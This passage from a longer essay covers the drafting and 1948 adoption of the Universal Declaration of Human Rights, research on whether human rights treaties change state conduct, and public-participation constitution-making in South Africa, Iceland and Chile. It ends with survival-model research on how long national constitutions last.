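He separates practical conclusions from the beliefs that support them. A Catholic may oppose torture because God made the victim, and a Marxist because torture serves a ruling class. Neither would sign a ban that required accepting the other's premise, but both can sign one that gives no reasons, and each can defend it at home with reasons their own people find convincing. Leaving out the reasons may even make the text more secure, since it does not depend on any one theory remaining popular.

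Maritain also saw a limit to agreeing on rights without agreeing on the reasons for them. When two rights conflict, the parties have to decide which one yields, and their differing reasons affect that decision. For example, Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion, which the Egyptian delegate feared would encourage foreign missionaries. He and the missionaries could both endorse freedom of conscience, but they disagreed about what it covered. Egypt stated its reservation but voted for the Declaration.

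The survey had little influence on the text. Humphrey and Cassin had written their drafts before UNESCO's committee reported, and the Commission, annoyed that UNESCO had intervened, voted 8 to 4 against circulating the report. The survey is also weak evidence of a worldwide consensus, because most of the replies came from Europe and North America. But the drafting shows that Maritain had described the method correctly. Glendon notes in *Foundations of Human Rights* that the Commission's members had surprisingly few discussions of why people have rights.

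### Forty-eight to nothing

The General Assembly voted late in the evening of 10 December. It first voted 45 to 6 against a Soviet resolution to postpone the matter for a year. At Poland's request it then voted on each article separately, and 23 of the 30 passed unanimously, as the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948) records. The whole text passed 48 to 0. The Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. The United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists Honduras and Yemen as not voting.

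Yugoslavia gave the most thoughtful of the communist objections. Its delegate complained that the text treated people as isolated individuals, devoted twenty articles to civil and political rights, and did nothing to protect national minorities. The last criticism is still sound. South Africa's governing party had won an election that May on a program of apartheid, so it could hardly endorse equality without distinction of race.

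None of the 58 member states voted against the Declaration, but they did not represent all of humanity. Only four were African, and one of those was South Africa. Hundreds of millions of people lived under colonial rule, and the governments that ruled them voted on their behalf. The committee had included a separate article confirming that the rights applied to colonial subjects. On the last night, Britain moved to replace it with a paragraph in Article 2 barring distinctions based on the status of a person's territory. The amendment passed by 29 votes to 17, with 10 abstentions, so the Declaration still covered colonial subjects but no longer in a separate article.

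Defenders reply that colonized peoples soon used the text against their rulers. In 1960, when many former colonies had joined the UN, the General Assembly's declaration on colonial independence called on all states to observe the Universal Declaration. This is good evidence that the new states found the text useful, but its later usefulness doesn't make up for their absence in 1948, when they might have added a right of peoples to govern themselves. They later added this right as the first article of both binding covenants.

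In 1947, while the Declaration was being drafted, the American Anthropological Association asked how it could be anything but a statement of the values of Western Europe and America. Glendon, in an exchange published by Harvard Law School, calls the Declaration imperfectly but "impressively multicultural", and points to the influence of Chang, Malik and Santa Cruz. By her count in *The Sources of 'Rights Talk'*, Latin American countries made up 21 of the first 55 UN members. Her examples are not decisive, since Chang had a doctorate from Columbia and Malik had one from Harvard. The roll call is stronger evidence, because Afghanistan, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey all voted in favor. Pakistan's foreign minister also defended the right to change religion by citing the Quran.

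### A declaration first, covenants later

Glendon describes how the Commission's members initially disagreed about what kind of document they were writing. Britain wanted a binding covenant and distrusted broad statements of principle. The United States and France wanted a declaration first and treaties afterward. Australia and India wanted an international body, such as a court, to hear individuals' complaints against their own governments. The Soviet bloc wanted none of these and tried to delay the work. The Commission decided to pursue all three, but the declaration soon took priority.

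The Declaration was much the easiest document to finish because it needed only one vote of the General Assembly, while each country has to ratify a treaty separately. In the United States, ratification required the Senate's consent, and southern senators would have seen a binding rule on racial equality as an attack on segregation. Roosevelt told the Assembly before the vote, "It is not a treaty; it is not an international agreement." Because it was not binding, governments conceded more than they would have in a treaty. The drafting also took under two years and ended during the Berlin blockade, when a longer negotiation might well have collapsed.

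The Declaration was not legally binding, and binding treaties took much longer. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to split the planned covenant in two, because Western governments did not want courts or committees judging social and economic rights in the same way as civil ones. It adopted both covenants in 1966, and they took effect in 1976, when enough states had ratified them. Individuals could not complain to a UN body about violations of the civil and political covenant until then, and they could do so only against states that had separately accepted the procedure. The Declaration's right to own property appears in neither covenant. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992 but has never ratified the other.

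Two treaties from the same period suggest that binding agreements on human rights were also possible. The General Assembly unanimously adopted the Genocide Convention one day before the Declaration, and it took effect in 1951. A group of Western European states signed the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, and its court opened in 1959. But the Genocide Convention covered a single crime, and the European Convention had a small group of fairly similar members. A binding text on every right for every country was much harder to produce, and the Declaration's backers were probably right that it could not have been ready in 1948. UNESCO also began with a declaration when it later took up genetics.

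### What happened to the words

The Declaration's wording spread quickly into national law. In 1995 the international lawyer Hurst Hannum reported an estimate that at least ninety constitutions written since 1948 contained rights copied from the Declaration or inspired by it. It is hard to tell which rights the Declaration inspired, however, because Humphrey had taken most of its rights from earlier constitutions. Spain's 1978 constitution requires courts to interpret its rights in line with the Declaration.

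*Getting to Rights* (2013), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and Beth Simmons, made a more careful comparison using a database of the contents of the world's constitutions. It found that drafters increasingly chose rights from the international texts, starting with the Declaration, even in countries that had not ratified the treaties. Ratifying the civil and political covenant made a country even more likely to adopt the rights in it. Few rights had become nearly universal. The study shows that the Declaration helped shape the set of rights from which later drafters chose, but a right in a constitution may still go unenforced, as happened in the Soviet Union under Stalin.

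### Whether treaties change conduct

Hersch Lauterpacht, the best-known international lawyer of the day, predicted in 1950 that the Declaration would have "no legal force and probably only inconsiderable moral authority". Researchers can't test this prediction directly because the Declaration applied to every country at once, leaving no comparison group. They have tested the effects of the treaties that followed, which some countries ratified and others did not.

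Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, assembled ratings for 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament. Countries that ratified treaties generally had better ratings than those that did not. But democratic and peaceful countries may both respect rights more and ratify more treaties, so she controlled for democracy, war, wealth, population and the previous year's rating, among other factors. She then tested whether practices improved with the number of years since ratification.

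In eight of her ten tests on worldwide treaties and their optional provisions, she found no statistically significant relationship between ratification and human rights practices. In the other two, on genocide and torture, ratification was associated with worse practices. Both results are fragile, because the genocide result lost its significance when she left out controls for fixed differences between countries, and the torture result lost it when she included them. The finding of little or no benefit is therefore firmer than the more famous finding of harm. She did find signs of better practices among ratifiers that were full democracies.

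Hathaway suggests that governments receive credit for the position they take, while almost nobody checks what they do afterward. Ratifying is easy, and it can relieve the pressure for harder changes. She names two other possible explanations for her results. Countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Later work has given more weight to measurement problems. The ratings rely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have looked harder for abuses over time and counted more acts as abuse. Christopher Fariss (2014) corrected for this with a statistical model and found that ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better practice, not worse. These changes in reporting may therefore explain much of the original puzzle.

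In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons looked for the effects of human rights treaties inside the countries that ratify them, because foreign governments rarely punish each other for mistreating their own citizens. She identified three ways ratification has an effect: it puts a right on the government's agenda, gives litigants a rule to cite in court, and gives campaigners a promise to organize around. She combined case studies, such as torture in Chile and Israel, with statistical comparisons across countries that allowed for the fact that governments choose whether to ratify.

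Simmons found gains in several areas, including fair trials, women's rights and torture, but mainly in countries that were partly democratic or in transition. Stable democracies had less to improve, and in stable dictatorships people could not safely sue or march. Her results can be consistent with some of Hathaway's, because a real effect in this middle group can disappear when researchers pool all countries.

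Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) also found mixed results. Governments often ratified treaties for show, but links to international civil society were associated with better practice. Their *Justice Lost* (2007) examined the most repressive states and found that treaties had no effect there, even many years later. The historian Brian Simpson, whom Glendon quotes, had called the underlying problem a paradox, since international legal machinery is supposed to establish the rule of law but works only where it already exists.

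When critics object that the Declaration lacks enforcement, its defenders mainly reply that its framers never expected an international body to do most of the enforcing. Cassin held that national jurisdiction would always come first, though it would no longer be exclusive. Glendon goes further and argues that the Declaration contributed more to the fall of apartheid and of communism in Eastern Europe than the treaties then in force did. Malik, who had once championed binding covenants, came to agree that people appealed to the Declaration far more often than to the covenants.

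Czechoslovakia's experience counts against the strong form of this claim. In January 1977 the playwright Václav Havel and more than two hundred others published Charter 77, accusing the government of breaking its own commitments. They relied on the two covenants, which the government had ratified and printed in the official register of laws a few months earlier. No court would hear the case, and the police arrested Havel and others. But the signatories could quote a rule that the government had published as law, which they could not have done with the Declaration alone.

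## South Africa, Iceland and Chile: drafting with the public

Only governments voted on the Universal Declaration, and most people first heard of it after it was finished. Drafters of national constitutions have since asked the public for much more help. South Africa did so in the 1990s, Iceland in 2011 and Chile in 2021. Each effort followed a crisis that had discredited the country's leaders, but only South Africa's led to a new constitution.

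The three outcomes are better explained by whether the people who could stop the draft had helped to make it than by how openly it was drafted. Iceland and Chile drafted more openly than South Africa did, but only South Africa adopted its draft.

| | Who wrote the text | Who could stop it | Had they been part of the bargain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993–1996 | Party negotiators set principles, then an elected assembly drafted | The negotiating parties, then a court | Yes, and the court applied the parties' own principles | In force since 1997 |
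| Iceland, 2011–2013 | 25 citizens, with no members of parliament | Two successive parliaments | No | Never enacted |
| Chile, 2021–2022 | 155 delegates, mostly independents and mostly on the left | Voters | Fewer than half had voted for delegates, and the right had too few seats to block anything | 62 percent voted no |
| Chile, 2023 | 24 experts, then 50 council members, mostly on the right | Voters | Most had voted for the council, but the left had too few seats to block anything | 56 percent voted no |

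### South Africa's two stages

In February 1990 South Africa's white minority government announced that it would negotiate with the movements fighting apartheid, the system of racial rule that denied most of the population a vote. Formal talks began in December 1991, according to ICLA's *South Africa country report*. The parties all agreed that the country needed a new constitution, but a disagreement over who should write it nearly ended the talks.

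The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes the deadlock over who should draft the constitution. The government and other minority groups were willing to hand over power, but they insisted on helping to draft the rules they would then live under. The liberation movements, led by the African National Congress (ANC), answered that only elected representatives could make a constitution, and that none of the negotiators had a mandate. Sieyès had made the same argument in 1789. It also suited the ANC, which expected to win any free election.

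In November 1993 the parties agreed to do it in two stages, with a check at the end:

1. The negotiators wrote an interim constitution, under which a coalition would govern. They attached 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and the preamble called these "a solemn pact".
2. All adults would elect a parliament, whose two chambers would sit together as a Constitutional Assembly. The assembly had two years to adopt a final text by two thirds of its members.
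3. A new Constitutional Court would compare every provision with the principles. The text would have no force until the Court certified it, and after that nobody could reopen the question in any court.

The principles required rights that courts could enforce, a role for minority parties in lawmaking and, in general, proportional representation. They also required special majorities for amendments and provincial powers not substantially smaller than those in the interim constitution. For a minority about to lose control of the army and the police, the principles were better protection than the two-thirds rule. The ANC won 312 of the assembly's 490 seats in April 1994, 15 short of two thirds. But if the assembly deadlocked, a majority could put its own draft to a referendum, where 60 percent would be enough, and the ANC had just won nearly 63 percent of the vote. It might well have passed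 a constitution without any other party's help. Even then, the Court would have had to certify that the text met the principles, however few votes the minority had won.

The elected assembly then asked the public what it wanted. One advertisement showed President Nelson Mandela calling in his own submission on a cell phone. The assembly distributed more than four million copies of a working draft around the end of 1995, and about 250,000 submissions came back, according to Conciliation Resources. Cyril Ramaphosa, who chaired the assembly, said more than two million people had taken part in all, though most had only signed petitions.

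Very little of this reached the text. For *Does Popular Participation in Constitution-Making Matter?*, Hudson (2020) searched the assembly's records and interviewed its members. One told him that they had taken organized groups far more seriously than "random comments by random individuals". Tony Leon, an opposition leader, gave a better reason for caution during the drafting. He said the parties represented all the voters, including those who never write in. The parties settled the hardest questions late, in private two-party meetings.

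Even so, 48 percent of South Africans said in a survey that they had felt part of the process. Hudson concludes that the campaign's real function was to educate people and make the constitution legitimate in their eyes. He thinks this was a respectable aim, and it probably was, though it fits poorly with advertising that promised to make people's views count.

### The Court says no, then yes

On 8 May 1996 about 86 percent of the assembly's members voted to adopt the constitution. Five political parties and 84 other objectors filed complaints, and the Court heard nine days of argument. On 6 September the Court refused to certify the text, though its judges called it a "monumental achievement".

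One defect was the amendment rule, which let two thirds of the lower house change most of the text, including the bill of rights, by much the same procedure as ordinary legislation. The Court held that the principles required special procedures as well as special majorities, and stronger protection of rights against amendment.

The judges found provincial powers the hardest question. They compared what the provinces had lost and gained, power by power. The provinces had lost some control over the police, higher education, local government and the pay of traditional leaders, which the judges did not consider substantial by itself. But the draft also made it easier for national laws to override provincial ones on every subject the two levels shared, and the judges found the combined loss substantial. The Inkatha Freedom Party, which cared most about provincial power, had walked out of the assembly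 and taken no part in its vote, but it could still argue its case before the judges and win on a principle that the negotiators had fixed in advance.

The assembly revised the text in October, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa certified it on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). According to LawLibrary's summary of the ruling, the provinces still had less power than before, but no longer substantially less. Changing the bill of rights now also takes the support of six of the nine provinces.

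A strict follower of Sieyès would object that unelected negotiators constrained a democratically elected assembly. The Court conceded that the negotiators had no mandate, and said that their interim constitution therefore had no claim to last. Only the principles bound the assembly, and only until certification. Since then, a large enough majority has been free to amend the constitution in ways the principles would have forbidden. The principles gave the minority a guaranteed starting point, but after that it had to rely on the amendment rule, the courts and its own votes.

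### Iceland's online council

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008. Protesters banging pots and pans brought down the government, and the left-wing coalition that won the April 2009 election began work on a new constitution. *Does Public Participation Really Matter?* (Hudson, 2017) describes what followed. Campaigners assembled 1,500 people, most of them picked at random from the voters' register, to discuss the nation's values. A second forum of 950 discussed the constitution. In November 2010 voters chose 25 drafters from 522 candidates. The law barred ministers and members of parliament from standing.

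Iceland's Supreme Court annulled the election over flaws in the ballots and voting booths, so parliament appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council. One declined, and the candidate in 26th place took the seat. The council was left unsure of its standing, so it had another reason to show that it had public support.

From April to July 2011 the council streamed its meetings, posted each draft online and took comments on its website and on Facebook. It received about 3,600 comments, along with 311 substantive proposals from Icelanders. Hudson compared the successive drafts and found that 29 of the proposals, just over 9 percent, matched a later change. A match doesn't prove that the proposal caused the change, since the council might have had the same idea anyway, but members who saw his list thought it reasonable.

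In the clearest example, an Icelander argued on 21 June that democracy depends on free access to information and cited a United Nations report on internet access. Three days later the draft contained a right to use the internet. Someone else then asked that access be uncensored, and in July the council made it "unrestricted".

Proposals about rights were about 16 percentage points more likely to succeed than proposals about institutions. Drafters can add a right to a list without taking anything out, whereas a country can have only one electoral system. Hudson regards 29 changes as an unusually high number, and it is high compared with South Africa. *When public participation matters* compares the council's text with drafts by experts and finds the council's version marginally better on some important points. But the 311 proposals came from only 204 people, fewer than one in a thousand registered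 voters. About three quarters of them were men, and nine men wrote nearly a quarter of the proposals.

The council approved its draft unanimously, but the existing constitution required parliament to pass it twice, with an election in between. Two opposition parties, the Independence Party and the Progressive Party, filibustered to keep the advisory referendum from coinciding with the presidential election of June 2012. The referendum took place in October instead. The draft won 66.9 percent of the vote, but only about half the electorate turned out, so roughly a third of eligible voters endorsed it. Parliament never held a separate vote on the bill. The two opposition parties won the election in April 2013.

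Hudson suspects that the council's independence from the parties helped the public influence the draft but also caused the draft to fail. With no party program to follow, the council's members listened to outsiders. But no party had promised its supporters anything about the text or won anything in it worth defending, and several had something to lose. The draft declared natural resources public property, which worried the fishing industry, and its changes to the electoral system would have shifted power away from rural districts.

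The other plausible explanation is delay. By 2013 the economy was recovering and the anger of 2009 had cooled, much as Elster would predict. Public support for the draft held up fairly well, and a poll still put it at 58 percent in January 2017. But the pressure on parliament had gone, and the parties kept out of the drafting were free to let the bill die.

### Chile's two drafts

In October 2019 the subway fare in Santiago rose by 30 pesos, about 4 cents. Students refused to pay, and within days protests over pensions, health care and schooling had spread across Chile, some of them violent. On 15 November most parties in Congress, from left to right, agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the 1980 constitution, which had been written by a commission appointed by General Augusto Pinochet's military junta. Despite many amendments, it still made policy hard for an elected majority to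 change. In October 2020, 78 percent of voters chose to replace it.

*How not to write a constitution* (Larrain, Negretto and Voigt, 2023) examines the convention that followed. It had 155 seats, 17 of them for Indigenous peoples, and nearly equal numbers of women and men. Independents could run on their own lists, and people who belonged to no party won 104 seats. Each clause needed the votes of two thirds of the convention, so 52 delegates could block it. The right won only 37 seats, in an election with 41.5 percent turnout and an unpopular right-wing president in office. Six months later, the right won nearly 44 percent of the seats in the lower house of Congress.

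The convention's committees worked by simple majority, which encouraged proposals that had no chance in the full convention. One committee voted 13 to 12 to abolish the Senate. The proposal failed in that form but influenced the debate for months. The convention streamed all its proceedings, and delegates came dressed as a dinosaur and as Pikachu, the Pokémon character. A delegate who had campaigned as a cancer patient admitted that he did not have cancer.

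The finished draft had 388 articles. It defined Chile as a state of several nations with separate Indigenous justice systems, guaranteed abortion and new social rights, and replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber of regions. On 4 September 2022, 61.9 percent of voters rejected it on a turnout of 85.8 percent, according to International IDEA's *Chile* (2022). Voters worldwide have approved about 96 percent of the new constitutions put to them. In 2021, while the convention sat, Congress had separately amended the existing constitution to protect people's brain data.

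The parties then tried again, with tighter control over the process. Congress appointed 24 experts to prepare a draft, which an elected council would revise. Independents could run for the council, but only on party lists. *Roll-call data and ideological estimates from two consecutive constitutional bodies* (Rozas, Henríquez and Mascareño, 2026) places 33 of the council's 50 members on the right or center-right. Clauses needed 30 votes, so the 17 members of the left and center-left were four short of a veto, nearly the reverse of the balance in the first convention. The majority rewrote much of the experts' draft, adding a property tax exemption for family homes and wording on unborn life that critics feared would restrict abortion. In December 2023, 55.8 percent of voters rejected this draft too, and the constitution of 1980 stayed in force.

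### Why Chileans voted no

The obvious explanation for why Chileans rejected the draft constitution in 2022 is that they disliked its contents. Alemán and Navia argue in *Chile's Failed Constitution* (2023) that the draft was radical and out of step with most Chileans, though they also blame amateurish delegates and an unpopular president.

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tested this in an experiment during the campaign, reported in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*. Interviewers showed people pairs of imaginary constitutions and asked which they preferred. The constitutions varied at random in whether Chile was one nation or several, how the legislature worked, who paid for pensions, and whether property or nature came first. If voters rejected the draft because of its content, people should have avoided constitutions that resembled it. On average they did not, and they preferred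 the draft's promise of state backing for pensions. Even those who planned to vote no were mostly indifferent, though they preferred constitutions that kept Chile a single nation.

This is good evidence that most voters did not hate the text. It is weaker evidence that content did not matter, because the experiment covered four features of a very long document and left out abortion. Voters might also accept each change separately but object to all of them together.

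Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez think voters were largely judging the government. President Gabriel Boric had tied his program to the draft, and support for his government was the strongest predictor of a yes vote in their models. But support for the draft began falling before Boric took office on 11 March 2022. In the polls that Larrain and colleagues collected, it fell from an average of 56 percent in January to 47 percent in February, as the first committee reports came out. By May it was 35 percent. Boric's unpopularity is very unlikely to have started the fall, though it may have deepened it.

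Trust in the convention fell from 51 to 43 percent over the same months, and people who thought badly of its work were more likely to vote no. Distrust fits the timing better, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the content, since most people learned about the proposals and the antics from the same news reports.

False claims also circulated, including one that the state would take people's homes. Piscopo and Siavelis (2023), in *Chile's Constitutional Chaos*, put more of the blame on illiberal forces on the right. The no campaign received 89 percent of private donations, according to LSE (2022). In an August 2022 experiment with 1,204 Chileans, reported by Good Authority, describing the draft as extreme and divisive raised opposition, while describing it as reasonable and consensual did not raise support. Still, the draft was polling at 35 percent in May, two months before the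 convention published the final text, and it got 38 percent of the vote in September. Misinformation could explain the result only if it did most of its damage early.

Compulsory voting is a more plausible explanation. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and 2021 but mandatory in 2022, and the number of voters rose from 7.5 million in the first referendum to 13 million, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Chile's constitutional process*. Claudia Heiss, a political scientist at the University of Chile, told The World's *Chileans categorically reject new progressive constitution* (2022) that the new voters were probably less informed about politics and more inclined to believe false news. These extra voters, some five million of them, could well have decided the outcome.

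New voters can't account for the whole change, however. About 5.8 million people voted to begin the process and only about 4.9 million voted for the draft, so at least about 900,000 of the original supporters did not vote for it. In the second attempt, voting was compulsory both for electing the council in May 2023 and for the referendum that December. Much the same electorate therefore gave the right a commanding majority and then rejected the draft it produced seven months later.

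Length is the hardest factor to judge because no study has isolated its effect. Larrain and colleagues suggest that the first draft grew so long partly because its drafters could not run for office for a year afterward, which gave them a motive to settle as much as possible while they could. A long text is harder to read and gives voters more to object to. But voters also rejected the 2023 draft, which had 216 articles, a little over half as many as the first. *The law and political economy of highly detailed constitutional regulations* (Guiloff and Lovera, 2025) treats that draft as highly detailed too.

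Both Chilean drafts came from a majority large enough to ignore its opponents, and both went to voters who had little to lose by rejecting them. After the first rejection, 79 percent of Chileans still wanted to change the constitution, so many had presumably voted no in the hope of a better draft. South Africa's negotiators could not count on getting a better deal later, since the likely alternative was more bloodshed, and they planned a referendum only if the assembly deadlocked. Larrain and colleagues recommend giving every important group a real say in drafting, even one that has just done badly in an election.

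That advice depends on the parties being able to speak for the voters. Hilbink (2024) doubts that they can, arguing that Chile's deeper divide was between the public and the political elite. Soto (2023), in *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile*, lists rejection of that elite among the likely reasons for the second defeat. Each draft would probably have been milder if the right had held 52 seats in 2021 and the left 21 in 2023, but voters who distrusted all the parties might still have rejected both.

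## How long constitutions last, and why

Iceland's and Chile's drafts never took effect, and most constitutions that do take effect don't last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, tracked the world's national constitutions since 1789, recording when each one ended and what might have made that more likely. They put the typical lifespan at nineteen years and argued that drafters can lengthen it through inclusion, flexibility and specificity. The evidence for the nineteen years is much stronger than the evidence for the three design factors.

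### When a constitution dies

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), the paper that grew into the book, defines a constitution as a document that calls itself one, claims to be the highest law, or creates or suspends a branch of government. By its definitions, a constitution ends when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. Changes to the text, however extensive, produce a new constitution only if they bypass the text's own amendment procedure. The American text of 1787 bypassed the procedure in the Articles of Confederation, so it counts as a replacement for them.

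This test is clear, but it is based only on form. By this count the Soviet constitution of 1936 lasted 41 years, although Stalin's government ignored its guarantees from the start. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Such mismatches between label and content seem unusual. Across 92 features, an amended text correlates with its earlier version at 0.98, compared with only 0.53 for a replacement and its predecessor.

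By 2006 the researchers had identified 792 constitutions. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. Britain is not in the sample. According to Life & Letters (2023), a University of Texas magazine, two graduate students read each constitution separately and answered 650 questions about it, such as whether it restricts the right to vote. Elkins and Ginsburg then reconciled their answers.

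### Nineteen years, not nine

A simple average of constitutions' lifespans would be misleading because 192 of them were still in force. Leaving those out would exclude many of the most durable, while counting their current age as their final age would treat a constitution written in 2003 as if it had ended after three years.

A survival model avoids this problem by working one year at a time. For example, it calculates what share of the constitutions that lasted ten years ended before their eleventh. Statisticians call this yearly risk the hazard. A constitution still in force counts as a survivor for every year it has completed and then drops out of the calculation. Multiplying the yearly survival rates together gives the chance of reaching a given age.

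The *Conclusion* of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* gives the predicted life expectancy as nineteen years, and Ginsburg and Melton, who co-wrote the book, repeated that figure in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014). It also fits the 2007 survival curve, in which half of constitutions have ended by age 18 and 19 percent are still in force at 50. The publisher's page for the book mistakenly states that "only half live more than nine years", while the Cline Center's page, at the University of Illinois, has the same sentence with "nineteen".

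If the risk is the same every year and half of constitutions last at least 19 years, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.5^(1/19), or about 3.6 percent. Out of 1,000 constitutions, about 36 would end in the first year and 35 in the second. About 500 would remain after 19 years, 250 after 38 years, and 160 after 50 years. A median of nine years would mean about twice the yearly risk and far fewer old constitutions.

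| | Median of 19 years | Median of 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Alive at 10 | 69% | 46% |
| Alive at 20 | 48% | 21% |
| Alive at 50 | 16% | 2% |
| Alive at 100 | 2.6% | 0.05% |

Ginsburg and Melton count 14 constitutions, out of more than 900, that reached the age of 100. If the median lifespan were nine years and the risk of ending were constant, fewer than one would be expected to last that long. This check isn't decisive by itself, because a mixture of very fragile and very sturdy countries could have a low median and still produce some constitutions that last a century. The nine-year figure may be a misprint, or it may be a raw median that makes no allowance for constitutions still in force. A 2006 draft of the lifespan paper had a median of eight years and a mean of 14.9.

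The published figures, including 19 years, are not fully consistent, but none is close to nine. Nineteen is sometimes treated as an average, which at a constant risk would imply a median of about 13. An extract from the book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) puts the peak risk, at age fifteen, at 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year. If that is the peak, half of all constitutions would last at least 25 years.

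A single world average also leaves out large differences between regions and periods. In the 2007 estimates, the mean lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The world mean was 21 years up to the First World War and 12 afterward. Nardi (2009), in *Book Review*, objected that Haiti and the Dominican Republic alone had produced some 7 percent of the world's constitutions and wanted to see the results without them. Jones, a law lecturer at Liverpool, used observed rather than predicted lifespans and found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada.

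### Renegotiating the bargain

In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, the book's theoretical chapter, Elkins and colleagues explain endurance with what they call a theory of renegotiation. A constitution begins as a bargain among groups that could each make trouble for the others. Then a war breaks out, one group grows stronger, or a president wants another term, and someone finds the old terms too restrictive. That party can accept the terms, change them through amendment or judicial reinterpretation, or discard the constitution. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each option and on whether others would resist. The theory takes the role of resistance from Weingast's model, in which citizens must coordinate against a ruler.

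The 2007 paper illustrates the options with presidents who faced a term limit. Mexico's presidents have obeyed theirs since 1917. In the 1990s the presidents of Brazil and Argentina had the limit amended and ran again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through hostile legislatures, so they oversaw new constitutions, in 1993 and 1999. Brazil's Getúlio Vargas, whose constitution barred his reelection in 1938, declared it void in 1937, when it was three years old and had few defenders.

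Flexibility makes it easier to work within a constitution, and inclusion gives more people a reason to defend it. Specificity makes violations easier to recognize, and a detailed text can promise particular benefits to powerful groups. According to *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), which applies the theory to American states, the three factors may also reinforce one another, so that important groups gain a stake in the constitution and work to keep it.

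Brazil's constitution survived partly because it let a president remove a limit on himself. A constitution that can be changed whenever a president wants could last a very long time without restraining anyone, so survival is a poor measure of success for a charter meant to limit power.

### What raises and lowers the risk

The 2007 paper estimates how much each factor multiplies the yearly risk of death, holding the others fixed. The last column applies those multipliers to the 3.6 percent worked out above.

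| Factor | Risk multiplied by | Yearly risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Coup in the past two years | 2.21 | 8.0% |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | 5.5% |
| Each new constitution in a neighboring country in the past five years | 1.12 | 4.0% |
| Each point of movement toward dictatorship on a standard scale | 1.09 | 3.9% |
| Each point of movement toward democracy | 1.02 (could be chance) | 3.7% |
| A court that can review laws | 0.57 | 2.1% |

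The effect of neighbors' new constitutions compounds, so three of them raise the risk of replacement by about 40 percent. Countries may be imitating their neighbors. Chávez, for example, credited Colombia's 1991 constitution as an inspiration. But neighbors also go through the same upheavals, such as the breakup of the Soviet Union, and the model can't fully separate the two explanations. Regime change matters less than one might expect, since only about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to dictatorship come within three years of a new constitution. Over half of all constitutions survive major shocks.

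Flexibility has the largest effect of the three design factors. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 percent for one that is one standard deviation harder. These chances correspond to yearly risks of being replaced of 0.7 percent and 4 percent. Part of the gap comes from how the data define the end of a constitution. If a country rewrites everything through an easy amendment procedure, its constitution is counted as surviving. If amendment is impossible, the country has to adopt a new constitution, and the old one is counted as ending, though both countries may have changed their rules equally often.

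The evidence for specificity has a different weakness, which is that the finding came before the theory. The researchers expected detailed constitutions to fail sooner, because detail gets in people's way. They measured detail by counting words and found that longer texts lasted longer. By 2009 specificity had become a main part of the theory. The reasons given for it are plausible, but the finding doesn't count as a prediction that came true. Ginsburg and Melton also suggest that detail is partly a sign of trust, because parties that trust each other can agree on more. If so, adding pages to a draft would not make it last.

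The evidence on inclusion is the weakest. Hundreds of old constitutions have no record of who took part in writing them, so the paper used indirect measures. Constitutions ratified by the public lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum confers little legitimacy. Those written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted slightly longer. Foreign occupation during drafting, which should make the process less inclusive, made no clear difference.

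In *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, the book's statistical chapter, Elkins and colleagues compare the effects of constitutional design to those of motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths by 39 percent. A rider can wear a helmet on any road, but a country's choice of design may depend on how well its factions already get along. Factions on good terms may find it easier to agree on an inclusive process and a flexible amendment rule, and they might have kept a rigid constitution just as long.

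### A smoker aged 122 and a Norwegian

The US Constitution scores badly on all three factors, since a closed convention wrote a short text that is very hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117 and reportedly eating two pounds of chocolate a week. At a constant risk of 3.6 percent a year, only about one constitution in 5,700 would last 237 years, the US Constitution's present age.

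The US Constitution may be less of an exception than they suggest. Their theory counts reinterpretation by courts as flexibility, and the Supreme Court has reinterpreted the Constitution a great deal. Ginsburg and Melton concede this, but add that few countries have courts able and willing to do the same. State constitutions may also have helped the federal one last, since they give Americans another place to put changing policies. Versteeg and Zackin show that these constitutions are long, detailed and frequently amended or replaced, like most constitutions abroad.

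Norway's constitution, adopted in May 1814 as Sweden prepared to take over the country, is the second oldest and follows the theory much more closely. Local parishes elected the assembly, and 37 of its 112 members were peasants. At 7,424 words, the text was longer than all but three of the 37 national constitutions written by then. After one parliament proposes an amendment, a parliament chosen in a later election must pass it by two thirds. Norwegians have amended the text in 67 different years, including to admit Jews to the country in 1851 and to extend the vote to all men in 1898 and all women in 1913.

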